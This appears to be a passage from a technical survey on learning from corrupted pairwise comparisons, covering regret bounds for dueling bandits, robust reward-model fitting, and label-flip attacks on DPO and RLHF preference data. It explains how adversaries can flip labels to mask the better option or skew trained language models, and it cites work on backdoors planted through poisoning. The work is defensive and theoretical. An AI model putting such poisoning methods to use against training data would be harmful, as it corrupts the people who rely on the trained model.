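A threshold of √T, which is 1,000 here, makes the two terms equal. The guarantee is then at most twice what it would be without protection, so its order of magnitude does not change. A lower threshold reduces the bound by less than half and tolerates fewer flips. A higher threshold raises the regret almost in proportion, even if no answers are corrupted.

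The failure above the threshold is partly a limit of the proof. Too many flips can make the best arm look worse than RCDB's error allowance accounts for, and the algorithm may then stop playing it. But the theorem does not show that this happens as soon as the number of flips exceeds the threshold.

No other algorithm can postpone the failure by much, though. With a threshold of √T or more, the clean regret is of order dC̄, and He and colleagues prove that any algorithm with that clean regret can fail at a corruption level of order C̄. Di and colleagues cite this result instead of proving a version for duels, but the calculation with ten arms gives the same dependence on the number of arms.

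A learner can also start cautiously and become less cautious over time. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives such an algorithm for a fixed set of arms, and not knowing C adds a term of C² to its regret bound. Over a million rounds, this term is small for a few dozen flips, but with 1,000 flips it equals the number of rounds. No bound of this form can do much better. If regret without corruption is of order √T and the corruption term depends only on C, that term must reach order T when C is about √T, up to logarithmic factors.

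### Small steps and large steps

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar trade-off for algorithms that search a continuous space of options. The paper mostly studies errors that fade over time, but two of its results allow arbitrary errors of unknown total size. The adversary sees the chosen pair and shifts the difference in utility between the two options, which changes the probability of each answer rather than flipping the answer itself. The shifts total at most order T^ρ.

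Their algorithm RoSMID compares its current option with a random nearby one and uses the answer to estimate which direction leads uphill. It then takes a step whose size is proportional to T^(−a), where the user picks a between 1/2 and 1. Small steps limit the damage from each corrupted answer, but they also slow down learning from honest ones. For strongly concave utilities, which curve downwards at least as fast as some parabola, the regret is at most of order

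dT^a + √d · T^((1−a)/2 + ρ) + dT^ρ,

up to logarithmic factors. On some problem without any corruption, it is also at least of order T^a.

The other result is for DBGD (Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent), an older method that works for any concave utility. When its parameter a is at most 1/4, its regret is at most of order √d · (T^(1−a) + T^(a+ρ)), and at least of order T^(1−a) on some uncorrupted problem. For DBGD, a smaller a gives more protection against corruption.

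| Algorithm | Setting | Order of clean regret in T | Regret stays sublinear for corruption below |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoSMID | a = 0.5 | T^0.5 | T^0.75 |
| RoSMID | a = 0.8 | T^0.8 | T^0.9 |
| DBGD | a = 0.25 | T^0.75 | T^0.75 |
| DBGD | a = 0.1 | T^0.9 | T^0.9 |

RoSMID's first row is possible, even though a learner with clean regret of order √T was supposed to fail at about √T flips, because small experiments lose very little utility when utilities are strongly concave. An option at distance x from the best one can lose as little as x² in utility, but the adversary needs a shift of order x to hide what the learner could find out there. A learner with a clean regret of 1,000 over a million rounds can choose options about 0.03 from the best one in every round, and the adversary then needs a total shift of about 30,000.

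Cheng and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. If an algorithm's clean regret is at most cT^a on strongly concave problems, a corruption budget of √c · T^((1+a)/2) can force regret of order T. They state the bound for numerical rewards, but the same calculation works for comparisons with a slightly different constant. The corruption budget at which RoSMID's regret becomes linear in T therefore has the best possible order for its clean regret. How low regret can be with less corruption is still an open question.

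Their simulations are consistent with this. When ρ was 0.5, RoSMID's regret grew more slowly with a = 0.8 than with the more cautious a = 0.9. At ρ = 0.95, regret grew linearly with a = 0.8 but stayed sublinear with a = 0.9.

### Why a pre-action adversary is easier to handle

The attack on two arms needs few flips because the adversary knows when the learner is comparing X with Y. Suppose instead that the adversary must prepare its flips in advance, and that the learner tests Y at random in 1 percent of rounds. The regret without corruption is still 1,000. But to hide Y's advantage throughout the game, the adversary must prepare 0.2 flips per round, or 200,000 in total, although the learner sees only about 2,000 of them. The regret of 199,000 is then less than the number of flips, so not knowing the budget need not push regret above a bound proportional to C. This holds only if the adversary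 cannot predict the tests.

Lykouris and colleagues use randomness in this way to adapt to any amount of corruption. Their algorithm runs about log T copies of an ordinary elimination algorithm and, in each round, picks copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). With 1,000 corrupted rounds, the tenth copy is picked about once in 1,024 rounds, so it receives only about one corrupted reward on average. It is slow but reliable, and when it rules out an arm, all the faster copies drop that arm too. The faster copies keep regret low if there is little corruption, and the slower ones correct their mistakes if there is more. With K arms, adapting this way adds a corruption term of order KC/Δ to the regret bound for each losing arm, up to logarithmic factors.

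Later work on linear bandits removed most of this extra regret. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) gives an algorithm for contextual problems that achieves regret of order d√T + d^1.5·C, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing C. The lower bound of He and colleagues rules out such a guarantee when the adversary chooses the corruption after seeing the learner's action. The guarantee would give near-optimal regret without corruption and sublinear regret at C = √T, and the bound shows that no algorithm can achieve both against that adversary.

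COBE, a more general method by Wei and colleagues, converts an algorithm that requires the corruption level as an input into one that does not. As He and colleagues point out, applying COBE to their algorithm, CW-OFUL, gives regret of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, the same as when the level is known. Here C is the largest change the adversary prepares in each round, whether or not the learner sees it, summed over all rounds. Di and colleagues note that the conversion does not work against the post-action adversary they study.

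## Is learning easier when the errors are milder than adversarial flips?

Lower bounds for adversaries may be too pessimistic for people who make honest mistakes, because they are not trying to hide the best option. Independent random flips only slow a learner down, even if there are hundreds of thousands of them. Small errors that consistently favor the wrong option are worse, and can force regret proportional to their total size.

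### Random flips

Suppose a judge reverses each answer independently with probability η, which is below one half. If X truly beats Y with probability p, the learner sees X win with probability

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2η)(p − 1/2).

As in Saha and Gaillard's simulations, every lead shrinks by the same factor, here 1 − 2η, and keeps its sign. The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner therefore stay the same, and the learner can find them without knowing η.

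Detecting the smaller gaps takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many if η is 0.2 and 100 times as many if η is 0.45. The table applies this to X and Y, with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds. The first two regrets are leading terms of the lower bound without an adversary.

| Errors | Flips | X's observed win rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | 69 |
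| Every answer reversed with probability 1/5 | 200,000 | 56% | 191 |
| Only the better arm's wins reversed, with probability 1/6 | Up to 100,000 | 50% | At least 100,000 if the better arm is unknown |

The flips in the last row are also random, but they all favor the worse arm. This is the coin-toss attack from the masking argument. It reverses at most half as many comparisons as the symmetric flips but does far more damage.

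If the learner knows how the errors arise, even one-sided errors do limited harm. A learner that knew the judge reversed one in six of X's wins and none of Y's could infer from a 50 percent win rate that X truly wins 60 percent. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, study ordinary bandits with known error rates, which may differ between arms. They were motivated by a survey technique in which people randomize their answers to protect their privacy. They prove a lower bound on regret and give two algorithms that match it. With symmetric flips, regret is at most of order log T/(Δ(1 − 2η)²) for each losing arm.

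A learner that needs the rewards themselves, and not just their order, also has to correct for symmetric flips. If η is 0.2, an 80 percent win rate appears as 68 percent, and under the Bradley-Terry model the estimated reward difference falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Subtracting η from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − 2η recovers the true rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for flips on average in the loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In tests on movie-review sentiment and on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the corrected version was more robust to label noise than ordinary DPO.

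In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) deliberately flip some preference labels to protect the privacy of the people who gave them. The model is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. They prove that when the learner collects comparisons as it goes, regret grows only logarithmically with T, multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η)². With a fixed dataset, n labels from this process are about as useful as (1 − 2η)²n unaltered ones.

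They also trained a language model with one billion parameters on 38,821 preference pairs. The second column below applies their formula to that number.

| Labels flipped | Equivalent number of honest labels | Win rate on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 97 | 53.0% |
| 37.8% | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 11.9% | 22,500 | 60.7% |

The starting model's win rate was 53.8 percent. With about 2,300 test pairs, chance alone can move a win rate by a percentage point, so only the last row shows a clear improvement. Ordinary DPO on unflipped labels reached 70.4 percent, but it is a different method, so flips may explain only part of the difference.

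### Errors that fade

People may also become more accurate as they learn what they want. Cheng and colleagues model this with the same kind of adversary as in their trade-off results. The adversary shifts the perceived difference in utility between the two chosen options, and in round t the shift is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. Options are points in a d-dimensional space, and utility is strongly concave.

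If ρ is 0.75 and the constant is 1, the limit falls from 1 in the first round to 0.1 in round 10,000 and 0.056 in round 100,000. The total error is at most of order T^ρ. If ρ is 1, the errors need not shrink over time.

Cheng and colleagues state a lower bound on regret of order

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

even for a learner that knows ρ. Errors with ρ up to one half therefore add nothing to the order of the regret from ordinary noise. Above one half, they dominate. With 100,000 rounds and ρ = 0.75, √T is 316 and T^ρ is about 5,600.

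Under the linear link function in the proof, an error of 0.056 shifts the probability of an answer by only 2.8 percentage points, but that is enough to hide a small difference in utility. Suppose two options differ by 0.056 and the learner doesn't know which is better. The adversary can cancel the difference in all 100,000 rounds without exceeding its limit. By the coin-toss argument, regret in one of the two possible worlds is at least 0.056 per round, or 5,600 in total.

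The errors in this example stay at the size the limit allows in the last round, T^(ρ−1), so over T rounds they add up to T^ρ. A looser limit in earlier rounds can only help the adversary.

The full proof extends this idea to d dimensions. The utility of an option is a weighted sum of its coordinates minus half its squared length. Each weight is +β or −β, and the learner doesn't know which. To hide one sign, the adversary cancels that coordinate's contribution to utility, so the learner can't distinguish the two possible signs. Cheng and colleagues first prove the bound for a learner that sees noisy utilities directly, then convert it to a bound for comparisons.

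They set β² to the error limit in the last round. The weight vector has length at most 1, so dβ² cannot exceed 1. Therefore d is at most T^(1−ρ) divided by the constant in the error limit. In the example, this limit is 17 dimensions. A second version of the proof uses linear utilities with smaller weights and gives the same bound.

### Does the number of dimensions matter?

The factor d in the T^ρ term is less certain than the dependence on T. To force regret proportional to d, the adversary must hide all d signs at once. The adversary in the proof cancels only one coordinate at a time, and its error limit is just large enough for that. Canceling all d coordinates at once can take an error d times as large. With linear utilities, the weights would have to be d times smaller to stay within the limit, which would remove the factor d from the T^ρ term.

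Results for ordinary linear bandits also suggest that the factor d is too large. The familiar dC term applies when C counts only the errors that the learner observes. If C instead sums the largest error the adversary could make for any option in each round, the best possible regret is of order d√T + √d·C, up to logarithmic factors, according to Di and Gu's comparison of results. The limit on fading errors applies to every option, so this C is of order T^ρ. With directly observed linear utilities, the corruption term is therefore at most of order √d·T^ρ, which for 100 dimensions is a tenth of d·T^ρ.

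### Taking smaller steps

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm RoSMID, which limits the harm from errors by taking small steps, can choose their size better when it knows ρ. It then sets its learning rate to

√(log T)/(d · T^max(1/2, ρ)).

Over 100,000 rounds, RoSMID's steps are about 18 times smaller for ρ = 0.75 than for ρ = 0.5. Its regret is at most of order d · max(√T, T^ρ), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound's dependence on T.

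The proof of the upper bound relies on strong concavity, which ensures that an option with nearly the best utility is also close to the best option, where errors do less harm. A rough bound on regret therefore limits the harm from errors, and this gives a tighter bound on regret. Cheng and colleagues repeat this step, and each repetition halves the amount by which the exponent of T exceeds ρ.

This last part of the proof also requires the errors to shrink over time. RoSMID compares closer and closer options, so an error of a given size distorts the estimated direction more in later rounds. If errors with a total of order T^0.75 can occur at any time, the best guarantee for RoSMID is of order T^0.83 instead of T^0.75.

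The simulations used five dimensions, a logistic link function and 100,000 rounds, with five runs for each setting. Cheng and colleagues used the last 1 percent of the rounds to estimate how fast regret was growing. For values of ρ from 0.5 to just below 1, the estimated growth exponent was below ρ. This agrees with the upper bound but is weak evidence about the worst case. The estimate is roughly the current regret per round divided by the average regret per round so far, so large regret in early rounds makes it smaller.

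In another experiment, the algorithms ran without ρ as an input. RoSMID performed best, and Sparring, in which two bandit algorithms play each other, came close despite having no regret guarantee. Doubler, an older algorithm whose guarantee requires a linear link function, did worst.

### Are fading errors really no easier?

Cheng and colleagues write that their lower bound only suggests that fading errors are as hard to handle as arbitrary ones. The bound has the same form as earlier bounds for arbitrary corruption, but those apply to flipped answers with either a finite set of arms or linear utilities. For strongly concave utilities, the best upper bounds for arbitrary errors are higher than the lower bound for fading ones. Arbitrary errors may be harder to handle, or better algorithms may match the lower bound.

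Fading clearly helps when there are only a few options with fixed differences between them. Suppose one of two options is better by 0.2. With ρ = 0.75, the error limit falls below 0.2 after round 625, and the adversary can no longer completely hide which option is better. A learner that knows ρ can discard early answers and wait until the observed lead is too large to be caused by the remaining errors. The regret due to errors then stays bounded however long the game lasts.

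Arbitrary errors with the same total do not have this weakness. Over 100,000 rounds, the limits add up to about 7,500, enough to hide a difference of 0.2 for about 37,500 rounds. The lower bound for fading errors avoids the problem by using differences that shrink as T grows. This is natural in a continuous space, which always has options only slightly worse than the best one.

### Several imperfect judges

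*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that gets feedback from M sources, such as human annotators or reward models. In each round, the learner takes a sequence of actions, and the sources compare the result with that of a fixed reference policy.

Each source's probability of preferring the learner's result may differ from the correct one. These differences total at most ω per source over all T rounds. The errors need not shrink over time, and they can depend on what has happened so far. Regret is the shortfall in the correct probability of beating the reference policy.

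The lower bound is of order max(√(T/M), ω). Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order d(√(T/M) + ω), up to logarithmic factors, for the case where the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment and rewards are linear in d features. For 10,000 rounds and an error budget ω of 30, the two terms compare as follows, without constants or the factor d.

| Sources | Noise term, √(T/M) | Noise and error terms together |
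|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 |
| 25 | 20 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 |

More sources reduce the noise but not the error term. Beyond about 11 sources, the error term is the larger of the two.

If the learner must also find out how its actions affect the environment, the upper bound has another term of order √T that does not shrink as M grows. All the sources judge the same sequence of actions, so extra judgments reveal nothing new about the environment.

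The ω part of the lower bound comes from the same coin-toss argument. One of two options is better by ω/T, and every source tosses a fair coin in every round, so the regret is at least ω/2 in one of the two cases.

The algorithm gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, much as RCDB does, and it needs an upper bound on ω. Shi and colleagues state that simply averaging the answers and treating the remaining error as random noise can raise regret to the order of ω√T, although their proof relies on earlier results for linear bandits instead of constructing a bad instance. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 10, ω√T is 1,000, while √T + ω is 110.

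### Total size or consistent direction?

The total size of the errors limits how much regret they can add, but doesn't determine it. Random flips with η = 0.2 lower X's win rate against Y from 60 to 56 percent. Over a million comparisons of X with Y, this adds up to ω = 40,000. An adversary with that budget can force a regret of at least 20,000 on a suitable problem, but the random flips raise the leading term only from 69 to 191.

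The random flips remove only a fixed fraction of each lead, while the errors in the lower bounds cancel the lead entirely, whichever option is better. When errors consistently cancel the lead, their total size determines how long they can continue and how much regret they cause.

The same distinction applies to groups of judges. If two judges favor one option and two favor the other just as strongly, their errors cancel in the average. If each of the four leans in an independent random direction, the error in their average is typically about half as large as each judge's own. If all four lean the same way, averaging does not reduce the error.

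## What can corrupted comparisons do to a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset?

In the problems so far, the learner chose which options to compare and could test a doubtful option again. Often, though, people make all the comparisons first. The learner then fits a reward model, a function that predicts any option's reward from its features, to those comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a policy, a rule for choosing actions or answers, to score well on that model. There are no rounds, so regret no longer applies. The relevant measure is instead the error in the learned reward, or how far the final policy's true reward falls short of a good policy's.

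The adversary's budget is now the contamination rate ε, the fraction of the dataset that it controls. The adversary usually sees the whole dataset before deciding what to change. It can flip more comparisons in a larger dataset, so some error remains however much data the learner has.

### An error that more data cannot remove

An adversary can also mask preferences in a fixed dataset. Suppose the dataset contains many comparisons of the same two answers, each answer appears to win half the time, and the adversary may have flipped up to 5 percent of the comparisons. The first answer's true win rate could then be anything from 45 to 55 percent. An adversary that can flip a fraction ε of the comparisons can hide a difference of ε between the win rates in two possible worlds if it flips comparisons in only one, and a difference of 2ε if it does so in both.

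Chance typically moves the observed win rate by about 1.6 percentage points with a thousand comparisons, and by only 0.05 points with a million. Even with a million comparisons, the adversary can still move the rate by 5 points.

In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that wins with probability p has a reward lead of ln(p/(1 − p)). The table shows which leads are consistent with each observed win rate when ε is 0.05.

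| Observed win rate | Possible true win rates | Possible reward leads | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% to 55% | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 75% to 85% | 1.10 to 1.73 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 85% to 95% | 1.73 to 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 90% to 100% | 2.20 upwards | Unlimited |

In the first row, any estimate is off by at least 0.20 in one of the possible worlds. In the last row, the true lead could be 2.2 or 20. The range of possible leads has a width of roughly 2ε divided by the slope of the logistic curve, p(1 − p). The slope falls from 0.25 at a 50 percent win rate to 0.0475 at 95 percent, so the same number of flips leaves a much wider range.

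The better answer is still obvious in a lopsided comparison, but the error matters when the learner uses such comparisons to rank answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose half the dataset compares answer P with a weak answer R, the other half compares Q with R, and P and Q each win 95 percent of the recorded comparisons. A reward model fitted to this data rates P and Q equally. But if an adversary flipped about 5 percent of each half, P's true win rate could be 90 percent and Q's 99.75 percent, in which case Q would beat P about 98 percent of the time.

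### Rare comparisons

So far the adversary has spread its flips evenly, but ε limits only their total. If the adversary puts all its flips on one pair that makes up a share q of the dataset, it can move that pair's win rate by up to ε/q.

Suppose a dataset compares each of ten answers with a reference answer equally often, and an adversary can corrupt a fraction ε = 0.01 of all comparisons. Each pair makes up a tenth of the data, so the adversary can flip a tenth of the comparisons for any one answer. That is enough to make a true win rate of 60 percent or 40 percent look like 50 percent. If the other nine answers are clearly worse than the reference, the learner cannot tell whether the tenth is better or worse than the reference. However it chooses, its expected shortfall in win probability is at least 0.05 in one of those two cases.

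With d answers, at least one pair makes up no more than 1/d of the data, so the adversary can move that pair's win rate by dε. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument to prove a lower bound for learners that observe numerical rewards. In its model, a policy makes H decisions in a row, and both the rewards and the effects of its actions are linear in d features. No algorithm can reliably keep its shortfall below order dHε, even if it can choose in advance how often each action appears in the data. Once d reaches 1/ε (100 features at a contamination rate of 1 percent), the adversary can control all the learner's data about one of the features.

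*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a similar lower bound of order dζ/n, where n is the size of the dataset and ζ is the total corruption. The bound holds even if the learner knows ζ. The theorem also concerns numerical rewards, but the ten-answer example shows that comparisons have the same problem.

### Recovering a ranking

In some cases a learner can remove the effect of corruption completely. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies how to recover the true strengths of items from a dataset that reports a win rate for some pairs of them. The honest win rates come from the Bradley-Terry model. The adversary knows all the honest data and the true strengths, and it can add or delete pairs or change their win rates as it likes.

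Exact recovery is possible here with enough comparisons per pair because the adversary corrupts whole pairs and leaves the others untouched. If the adversary instead flipped 5 percent of the comparisons in every pair, no pair would be uncorrupted, and the ambiguity in the table above would return.

The most dangerous attack divides the items into two groups and changes only the comparisons between them. In an example from the paper, five items have strengths 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and the dataset covers seven of the ten possible pairs. Three of those pairs link the first two items to the other three. By changing these three win rates, the adversary makes the whole dataset fit strengths of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. The weakest item then appears second best, and the strongest appears third. The data still look consistent because the unchanged comparisons within each group also fit the new strengths.

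With unlimited comparisons per pair, the true strengths are recoverable if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, honest pairs between the groups outnumber corrupted ones. Recovery therefore depends on which pairs are compared as well as on the amount of corruption. If a dataset consists of two large clusters with only a few pairs between them, an adversary can change the relative ranking of the clusters by corrupting those few pairs. Agarwal and colleagues found that two real datasets, of GIFs and YouTube videos, each had a division where corrupting a single pair was enough to do this.

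Choosing pairs at random avoids such weak points. With enough random pairs, the true strengths can be recovered if the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of each item's pairs, but not if it may corrupt more. The threshold is a quarter and not a half because the adversary can split the items into two equal groups and corrupt only pairs between the groups. These make up about half of each item's pairs, so by corrupting a quarter of all the item's pairs, the adversary corrupts about half of those between the groups.

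The paper's algorithm detects corruption by checking cycles of comparisons. In the earlier example with strengths 12, 8 and 3, the odds are 12 to 8 for X against Y, 8 to 3 for Y against Z and 3 to 12 for Z against X. Their product is 1, as it must be for uncorrupted win rates. If an adversary makes X and Z look evenly matched, the product becomes 4, so at least one of the three pairs must be corrupt. The algorithm uses a linear program to find pairs that could account for all the inconsistent short cycles, removes the most suspicious pairs and estimates the strengths from the rest.

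The guarantee for this algorithm covers far less corruption than the one-quarter threshold. In the paper's simulation with 50 items, the guarantee would hold only if at most about 0.4 percent of each item's pairs were corrupted, but the experiments corrupted 5 to 25 percent. The algorithm's error still stayed nearly constant until corruption became too high, while the errors of two standard methods rose steadily.

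In a third setting, the adversary controls people rather than pairs or single comparisons. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) considers malicious voters who know the true strengths. If half the voters are malicious, the learner cannot recover the strengths, because the malicious voters can vote exactly as honest voters would if the strengths were different, and the learner cannot tell which half is honest.

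### How well the data cover good behavior

When a policy takes many steps, each comparison is between two sequences of actions. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary alter both the labels and the recorded features of the sequences in a fraction ε of these comparisons. Its method looks for the reward weights that best explain the data after leaving out the fraction ε that fits worst. It alternates between choosing which comparisons to leave out and refitting the weights.

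When the data cover some behavior poorly, the method also uses pessimism. It considers all the reward models that are still plausible and looks for a policy that does well under the least favorable one. This makes the policy less likely to choose actions that seem good only because the data contain little information about them.

The best guarantees require uniform coverage, meaning that the average squared difference between the compared options is at least ξ in every direction of the feature space. If each of d features gets an equal share of the comparisons, ξ is about 1/d. An error of order ε/ξ is then of order dε, as in the lower bound.

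Real datasets rarely cover every direction. A weaker condition requires them to cover only the behavior of the policy the learner hopes to match, but then the guarantees depend less favorably on ε. The table omits all other factors and assumes a large dataset.

| What the data cover | What the adversary changes | Shortfall grows like | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction | Labels and features | Nearly ε | About 0.01 | About 0.0001 |
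| A good policy | Labels and features | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| A good policy, under a different coverage condition | Labels and features | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A good policy | Labels only | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first three rows are from Mandal and colleagues. Their rate is ε^(1/4) because their method has to estimate how the best achievable reward changes with the reward weights by trying many nearby weights. Under the different coverage condition, the method can estimate this change directly, which improves the rate to √ε. The last row is from *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025), which studies single decisions instead of sequences.

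The √ε arises because these proofs bound an average squared error. If the adversary changes every label for a kind of comparison that makes up a fraction ε of the data, the error on those comparisons can be of order 1. The average squared error is then only of order ε, and its square root is of order √ε.

These guarantees also weaken as sequences get longer. In their summary of results, Mandal and colleagues give a factor of about H³ under uniform coverage, so doubling the number of steps H makes the bound up to eight times as large. Their theorem also has a factor of e^(2L), where L is the largest length of a sequence's feature vector. L can be as large as √H, so this factor can reach about 22,000 for 25 steps. Zhou and colleagues had pointed out that an earlier version of the proof wrongly omitted a similar exponential factor, 1/κ. Their own bounds include it, giving a lasting error of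 order ε/(κξ) under uniform coverage.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several agents, each with its own preferences. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The error is the sum of what each agent could still gain by such a change.

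With uniform coverage, this total grows nearly in proportion to ε and to the number of agents. The theorem also has a factor of e^H, missing from the paper's summary, which is about 22,000 when H is 10 steps. Under weaker coverage, the bound grows like √ε and H^(5/2). The data must cover both the equilibrium and what happens when any one agent deviates from it, since otherwise the learner cannot tell whether deviating would benefit that agent. Finding such an equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm with the same √ε rate for a less demanding kind of equilibrium.

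None of these three papers on preference data proves a lower bound. The dHε lower bound of Zhang and colleagues shows that the linear dependence on ε under uniform coverage is the best possible, but their upper bound for numerical rewards is about H² times larger. With weaker coverage, the gap between ε and √ε remains, and Nika and colleagues say it is an open question whether weaker coverage makes the problem harder or the algorithms can improve.

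### Random and adversarial flips in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, but Zhou and colleagues show that for log-linear policies, DPO and RLHF both reduce to estimating the weights of a logistic regression, so flipped labels affect them in similar ways. The main difference is that RLHF with pessimism needs data that cover one good policy, while the guarantee for DPO needs data that cover every policy it might choose.

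If labels flip at random with a known probability η, the lasting error disappears. *Provably Robust DPO* proved that the shortfall of its corrected method shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) with n comparisons. Zhou and colleagues improve this rate to n^(−1/2) for the same method, so a hundred times as much data reduces the bound on the shortfall by a factor of ten instead of about three. If an adversary chooses the flips, the same method has a lasting error of order √ε/κ.

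When comparisons are flipped both at random and by an adversary, the order matters, because the correction for random flips divides the observed lead by 1 − 2η, which is 0.6 if η is 0.2. If the adversary acts after the random flips, the correction also magnifies the adversary's changes, so a shift of 5 percentage points becomes 8.3. If the adversary acts first, the random flips shrink that shift to 3 points and the correction restores it to 5. So when people randomize their answers to protect their privacy, later tampering can do more harm.

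The choice of loss function can limit the influence of each label. If a model gives an answer a 99.9 percent chance of winning and a flipped label marks it as the loser, the usual logarithmic loss is 6.9, and it grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches 1. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is never more than 1. It also penalizes large departures from the starting model more strongly than DPO does, so the data need to cover only one good policy.

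SquareχPO's guarantees apply to general classes of policies, including nonlinear ones, but assume that each label independently has probability ε of coming from an arbitrary bad source. This adversary is weaker than one that inspects the finished dataset and picks the most damaging labels. When labels are flipped at random at a known rate, the shortfall again shrinks like n^(−1/2).

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) allows an adversary to flip any K labels. For log-linear policies, flipping a label changes its contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount that depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. The learner can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage, and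 Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight.

The guarantee limits how far the trained policy can be from the one DPO would have learned on the clean data, for any set of K flips. The bound is the sum of the harm from flips that remain after trimming and the harm from discarding honest data. But its simplest form, which uses only the damage scores, is never better than the corresponding bound for ordinary DPO. If 30 percent of labels are flipped and all comparisons have the same score s, the flips can change ordinary DPO's average gradient by at most 0.3s, while the bound for Trim-K is about 1.03s. Trimming has a better guarantee only if the removed comparisons have clearly higher scores than the rest and removing them changes the honest gradient little.

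Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and measured how far each policy was from the one that DPO learned from clean labels. When the flips hit the comparisons with the highest scores, the distance was 0.155 for DPO and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which removes the same comparisons that the attack corrupts. When an attack steered the policy towards a chosen target, the distance was 0.118 for the best version of Trim-K and 0.130 for DPO with the same regularization (a penalty for moving away from the starting point).

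The learner also has to supply K. The guarantee fails if the true number of flips exceeds K, and if K is much too large, the learner needlessly discards uncorrupted comparisons.

### What a learner gains by choosing its comparisons

If an adversary can flip a fraction ε of the answers in a dueling bandit, its budget over T rounds is C = εT. Dividing the post-action lower bound, which is of order dC, by T gives a loss of order dε per round, the same order as the lower bound for fixed datasets. With eight features and ε = 0.01, the loss from flips is 0.08 per round, ignoring constants and the factor 1/κ. The loss from ordinary noise, d/√T, falls to 0.08 per round after 10,000 rounds and to 0.008 after a million, so further rounds barely reduce the total loss per round.

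Choosing comparisons therefore does not improve the worst-case order against an adversary that sees each choice. It helps if the adversary must commit its flips in advance and all of them count toward C. Saha and Gaillard's corruption term of 4C then adds at most 4ε per round, regardless of the number of arms. A fixed dataset lacks this protection because the adversary can see which comparisons it contains and target the rarest with its flips.

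A learner that collects its own data can also make sure that no important comparison is rare. Zhang and colleagues give an example with numerical rewards in which a learner fails because data on one option are rare. Suppose the adversary can control 5 percent of a dataset, and only 5 percent of the data are about option 1. Option 1 appears to give a reward of 1 every time, and option 2 gives a reward of 1 half the time. The data could all be honest, or every result for option 1 could be false and its true reward always 0. A learner that does well on honest data has to choose option 1, so if the data are corrupted, its reward is one half lower on average than if it had chosen option 2. This is true even if the learner knows that the contamination rate is either zero or 5 percent.

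If the learner instead tries each option half the time, the same adversary can falsify at most 10 percent of option 1's results. An option that never gives a reward would then seem to give one at most 10 percent of the time, and the learner would reject it. These tests add a lot of regret if every round counts, so they do not remove the trade-off for an unknown corruption budget. But they may be worthwhile if only the final policy matters.

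Finally, a learner can replace lopsided comparisons with close ones. In the example with P, Q and R, once P and Q have both done well against R, it could compare them with each other. If Q truly beats P 98 percent of the time, flipping 5 percent of those comparisons only lowers the observed rate to 93 percent. The designer of a fixed dataset can compare every pair equally often, but cannot know in advance which pairs will need extra comparisons.

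## What do the bounds imply for training language models on human preferences?

Developers usually train a language model on preferences after it has learned to imitate example conversations. People, or another language model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then use these choices to fit a reward model, as in RLHF, or to train the language model directly, as in DPO. Both methods penalize moving away from the starting model, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes. Developers may collect all the comparisons at once or gather new ones as the model changes.

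Preference training can be a small part of a language model's training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), it consists of DPO on 9,369 pairs and is followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

| Preference training | Counterpart in the theory |
|---|---|
| A prompt | The situation the learner sees at the start of a round |
| Candidate answers | Arms |
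| The model's internal description of an answer | The d features |
| False labels | The corruption budget C, or the contamination rate ε |
| A dishonest annotator, who sees both answers | A post-action adversary |
| Someone who plants labels before developers choose which pairs to use | A pre-action adversary |
| One round of collection | A fixed dataset |
| Many rounds of collection | A dueling bandit |

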